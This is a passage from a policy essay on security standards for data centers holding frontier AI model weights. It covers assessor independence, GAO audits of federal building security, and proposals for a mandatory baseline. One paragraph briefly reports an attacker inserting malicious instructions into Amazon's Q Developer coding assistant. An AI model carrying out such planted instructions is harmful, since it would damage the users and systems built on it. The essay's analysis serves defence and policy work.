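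It would be fair to divide inspections by physical layout, with each developer inspecting its own cage and one independent assessor inspecting the entrances, loading dock, management network and staff records for everyone. If developers each negotiated their own terms with the landlord, the one with the weakest contract might never hear about a broken lock that threatens all of them.

A host that hires and pays its own assessor can replace a strict one, and a developer that shares a host with a competitor might use an assessor to learn about its rival. A regulator could instead assign assessors from an approved list and charge the host a fixed fee. The assessor would report a dangerous failure to every affected developer at the same time, without naming any tenant or describing any tenant's equipment.

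Government inspectors would have more authority and, for the top levels, better knowledge of state attackers. Belfield suggests they could check chips for tampering and compare what they see with the site's usage reports. He cites inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent in an industry with dangerous products and commercial secrets. A private host abroad may be less willing to admit American officials, so an international standard would need inspectors that more than one government trusts.

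### How well agencies follow the building standard

The Interagency Security Committee's standard for federal buildings has had levels, assessors and written procedures for decades, but agencies still follow it unevenly. In 2017 GAO examined how four agencies, including the Forest Service and the Federal Aviation Administration, assessed the security of their buildings. None of them used a method that fully met the standard, so they were not properly grading the tens of thousands of buildings they were responsible for.

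GAO also examined what happens after an assessment. The Federal Protective Service, which protects thousands of federal buildings, made more than 25,000 security recommendations between fiscal years 2017 and 2021. Tenant agencies didn't respond to over half of them, and they didn't carry out many of the measures they had approved, often because of cost. Some of the recommendations may have been poor value, and an agency can reject a recommendation if it documents the risk it is accepting. Agencies didn't do this for the recommendations they left unanswered.

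In 2024, GAO investigators tested guards at federal buildings by making 27 covert attempts to bring in prohibited items, such as batons and pepper spray. The guards missed the items about half the time. An auditor could have confirmed that each building had guards, a screening station and a written procedure without discovering how often the guards missed prohibited items.

This record suggests that an AI standard should set a deadline for each recommendation, and that a site should lose permission to hold the weights if nobody responds by then, instead of carrying on by default. Funding should be committed before the weights arrive, because a tenant that has already moved in has a strong incentive to postpone spending. Covert tests should cover the staff who control entry to the site as well as the network.

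### Should the baseline be mandatory?

*The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls on the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, as the government has already done for energy and communications. The government would then choose a lead agency, decide which companies belong to the sector and develop security standards for it. ARI would include data centers, chipmakers and companies that deliver AI services, so hosts would be covered from the start.

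ARI's central argument is that an attack or flaw at one company can harm others. A handful of developers supply models to hospitals, banks and government agencies, and a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it. In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon's coding assistant Q Developer. The compromised version had 964,000 installations, and the instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. In March 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Customers of either service could have been harmed even if their own security was excellent.

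A mandatory minimum would also keep careless companies from gaining an advantage over careful ones by spending less on security.

But designation alone wouldn't create a mandatory minimum, and ARI separately asks Congress to give the executive branch the power to set security baselines. The legal definition of critical infrastructure also fits theft badly, because it concerns systems whose "incapacity or destruction" would be debilitating, and copying a model leaves the original running. A sector plan built around that definition might focus on power failures and sabotage and pay too little attention to the weights, so Congress would have to cover theft explicitly.

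Opponents of a mandatory baseline can cite CMMC as evidence for most of their arguments. It was expensive, especially for small firms. Two days before the review period ended, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that "Compliance doesn't equal security". She described compliance as a check at a single point in time. GAO's covert test results support her. A company that must satisfy a checklist may also move its best security engineers from finding new weaknesses to collecting evidence about old ones.

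Fixed controls can even rule out better designs. Comer and Young propose a data center without a network, where a rule that every site must run network intrusion detection would make little sense. A drafter can avoid this problem by letting a site substitute another measure if an independent assessor agrees that it stops the same attacker. This makes the assessor's judgment more important and gives companies more room to argue for cheaper measures.

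The hardest objection to answer is that the standards could be obsolete by the time they take effect. Crowell & Moring's alert *CMMC for AI?* (2026) traces CMMC to the defense act for 2020, but the Defense Department only started putting it into contracts in November 2025, almost six years later. At the same pace, the framework that Congress ordered in December 2025 would reach contracts in late 2031. Developers release new frontier models several times a year, and attackers now have AI agents.

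Congress could reduce the delay by putting only the durable parts in law: which models are covered, which class of attacker each level must stop, and who may inspect. An agency could then update the list of controls every year and issue urgent changes when researchers break a common protection. Hosts would still need several years' notice for any requirement that involves changes to buildings or chips.

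Applying the mandatory part only to models graded High or Extreme, and to the sites that hold them, would answer most of the cost objection. Belfield expected regulation of the frontier to concern about five to ten of the biggest companies in the world. A two-person security firm that can't afford an assessor would not need one unless it hosted such a model. If it did, the cost of the assessment would be a poor reason to let it keep the weights without basic physical security.
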